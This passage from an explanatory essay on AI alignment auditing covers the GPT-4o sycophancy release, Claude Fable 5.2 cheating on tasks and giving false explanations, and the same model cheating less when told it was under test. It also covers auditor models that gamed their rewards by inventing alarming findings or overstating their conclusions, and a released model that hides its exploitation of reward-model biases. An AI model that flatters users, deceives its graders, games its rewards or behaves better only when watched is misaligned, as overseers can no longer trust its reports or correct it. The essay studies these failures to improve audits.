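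The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results from users.

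The results of OpenAI's user trials were less independent of training than they appeared, because these trials generally count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the same kind of rating was now part of the reward. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people could score well in both training and the trials. Of the checks, only the testers' review caught the problem.

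OpenAI now promises to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. One case isn't enough to tell how often such impressions are false alarms. A developer can learn more from these impressions by asking testers for examples, then auditing a random sample of outputs for the specific fault they describe.

### False claims by Claude Fable 5.2

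The opposite mistake is to assume that a flagged output is harmless and the grader is wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model.

When peralice first read the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations sounded honest, so peralice thought the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the explanations were false. They gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. An auditor who settles disputes by reading the model's own account could therefore dismiss flags that caught real cheating. For a program, the auditor should read or run the code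 before blaming the grader.

The same post suggests that audits should not rely only on outputs from obvious tests. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

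The GPT-4o release and the Fable 5.2 results show how people can misjudge the evidence in an audit. No public evidence links either one to a grader trained jointly with the policy, so neither is a known example of silent collusion.

### Training models to carry out audits

People can read only a few outputs, so developers also use language models as auditors. These auditors question a target model over many turns and report any worrying behaviour. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to do this. Early versions of this auditor exploited their own rewards.

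An auditor rewarded for how concerning its findings looked learned to manufacture alarming ones. Another received a pass-or-fail reward for investigating targets whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour, and it learned to describe conclusions it had not established. A developer who relied on either auditor might have believed that a harmless model was dangerous or that a superficial investigation had been thorough.

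Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. They also had to include targets with nothing to hide to keep false alarms rare. When half of the training used such targets, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The auditor learned to vary its questions systematically instead of pressing the target to confess.

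The researchers knew which behaviours they had planted, so they could tell when the auditor was wrong. A developer looking for silent collusion does not know whether there is a shared error or what it is. Targets that resist investigation are also harder to audit. Rosu and Wang cite earlier work in which existing auditing systems largely failed against targets trained to withstand them, although their own new auditor did transfer to some targets with trained-in behaviours.

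In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so, which makes it a test closer to the problem of a flawed grader. They based it on a model that four human teams had investigated in an earlier exercise. Developers can use the released model to test both human and automated auditors before relying on them.

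The target model may also recognise an automated audit as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. More transcripts of the same kind would make the measured failure rate more precise but would not correct for that effect, so human reviewers also need to sample outputs from ordinary use.
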